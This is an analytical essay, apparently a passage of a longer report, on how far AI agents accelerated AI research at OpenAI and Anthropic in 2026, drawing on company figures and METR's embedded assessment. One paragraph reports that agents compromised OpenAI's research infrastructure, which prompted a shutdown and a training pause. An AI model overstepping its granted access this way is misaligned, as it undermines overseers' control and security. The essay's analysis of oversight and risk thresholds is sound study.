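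OpenAI also classified its coding agents' text by type of research work, using an Epoch AI scheme that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Every category grew between January and August. Research and infrastructure code was the largest in January. Technical help and the monitoring of training runs grew notably, while high-level planning remained a very small share of the text.

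Plans are short, so this measure is weak evidence of how little planning agents do. Deciding to drop a line of research may take one sentence, while carrying out that research may take thousands of lines of code, and this would be true even if agents made every decision. OpenAI's explicit statement is better evidence. It says that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

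OpenAI's most useful figure for assessing the two positions is how often people intervened in successful tasks. The company used an AI classifier to examine researchers' sessions, kept those where it could establish what had happened, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

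People usually still had to help during tasks that would take most of a day. The figure doesn't include how long they spent helping. An engineer who rescued an eight-hour task by typing one sentence saved almost all of that time, but one who had to read logs for an hour saved noticeably less. Some interventions may also have been unnecessary because the work would have succeeded anyway. OpenAI could record the minutes people spend on each task, and leave a random sample of tasks alone to see how many still succeed.

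A less formal measurement shows that people are spending less time helping researchers fix broken experiments. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for this, but attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main technical support channels also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. Agents now provide some of the help that each faulty experiment used to require from human experts.

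People also slowed the research on purpose. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On August 7, it restricted its Astra model further because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the processors allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59.2%. Increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of that drop, so total use hardly changed. People could therefore slow the development of a particular model even though agents were doing much of the work.

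### METR: about twice as fast

The most independent measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people from METR worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, until October 29. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

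METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could decline requests for data and delete non-public information from the report. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews and neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions.

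Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the old pace. The public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's score had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

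That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The newest models also fail fewer and fewer of the benchmark tasks, which makes further gains harder to measure.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was, which would favour the lower estimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. In that case, a comparison with those developers would understate its progress, and the higher estimate would be the better one. There is not enough public data to tell which explanation is right.

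#### How much of the doubling is due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup in AI progress. It thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one researcher it interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but Anthropic's own staff disagreed among themselves.

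The 80% applies to the increase in pace. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, so without AI the pace would be 1.2. AI therefore makes progress 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast, the same factor the AI Futures Project used in its November forecast. If the new pace were instead 1.3 or 3, the same 80% would give factors of about 1.2 and 2.1.

This estimate comes closest to measuring human hours per unit of improvement. If the same staff now make progress 1.7 times as fast because of AI, each unit takes about 40% fewer of their hours than it would without AI. That fits the transient position, which predicts that the hours will keep falling generation after generation, but one estimate cannot show a continuing fall. The units are steps on a benchmark index, so they leave out whatever the benchmarks miss. The most obvious omission is open-ended research,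 which agents did badly in the experiments described earlier.

METR's finding on bottlenecks is harder to assess. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This seems at odds with Anthropic's remark in June that human review had become a bottleneck. Both could be true, because slow review can waste a lot of effort without preventing acceleration, and the automated reviewer may have eased the problem by October. Outsiders can't check because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes.

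#### What Anthropic took out

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, other intermediate measures, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

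Mowshowitz reports that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Their change of view after seeing the hidden evidence is some reason to think the evidence was strong, though it is a poor substitute for seeing it.

Anthropic's position changed during the same months. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). Brinsa writes that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

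Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2, which Cotra describes as overall progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in its filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has. The company has conflicting incentives, because a high figure appeals to investors but also brings forward whatever the safety policy requires.

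### Who still chooses

None of these measurements showed AI choosing what to research without people. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on November 30, says that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The primer's wording is very close to OpenAI's in September, so it may not be independent confirmation.

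This is compatible with both positions. Someone who approves one project a month and someone who redirects agents ten times a day are both setting priorities, but only the second is likely to delay the work. Telling these cases apart would require companies to publish how many hours their staff spend on such decisions for each new model, and how long agents wait for those decisions.

### The people outside the research staff

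Besides their own research staff, developers rely on paid outside specialists, such as doctors, lawyers and programmers, to write training problems, sample answers, and the tests or marking schemes that go with them. The company measurements omit this work, because OpenAI's ratio compares agents with its own research organisation and Anthropic's figure is code per engineer on its own staff. Neither company's account includes its spending on human-made training material, so readers can't tell from them whether the total human input to a new model rose or fell in 2026.

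Spending would only partly answer that question. A company's bill can double because it bought twice as many hours or because it replaced students with surgeons, who charge more per hour. Even if the hours rise, the hours per unit of improvement can fall, as the table illustrates with invented numbers.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked by research staff | 2.0 million | 2.4 million |
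| Hours bought from outside specialists | 1.0 million | 3.0 million |
| Total human hours | 3.0 million | 5.4 million |
| Units of improvement | 1 | 2 |
| Human hours per unit | 3.0 million | 2.7 million |

In this example, purchases triple and total human hours rise by 80%, but each unit of improvement takes 10% fewer hours. If purchases had quadrupled, each unit would have taken more hours than before. Heavy buying of expert data therefore fits the transient position as long as improvement grows faster than total human hours. It would support the structural position if hours per unit stopped falling over several generations of models.

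The hours people work on AI improvement can rise because each hour has become more productive. A problem with an automatic test takes specialist time only once, however often models attempt it. If better training methods produce more improvement from each problem, a company with money to spend has a reason to buy more problems.

The human hours needed per unit of improvement can also rise, because once models can solve the easy problems, specialists have to write harder ones, which take longer. If a problem that takes forty hours to write replaces one that took an hour, it must produce forty times as much improvement to keep the hours per unit level. Machine-written problems and verifiers, such as those of Absolute Zero and Veritas, could take over some of this work, but the tests of those systems covered narrow fields or relied on comparison with official human verdicts.

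Purchased training material also limits the pace of AI improvement differently than research decisions do. A thousand specialists can write problems at the same time, months before a training run needs them. A decision that depends on the latest result can't be made in advance, so a few hours spent on it may delay a project more than a million hours of problem-writing.

| Research inside the company, 2026 | Data | Problems | Checks | Learning algorithm | Choice of results | Purpose |
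|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Human text; purchases not stated | People set the goals; Claude proposes some experiments | Tests, an automated reviewer and human review | People, with Claude writing most of the merged code | People, with suggestions from Claude | People |
| OpenAI | Human text; purchases not stated | People set priorities and delegate tasks | Evaluations and monitoring, with people judging results | People, with agents writing code and troubleshooting | People | People |
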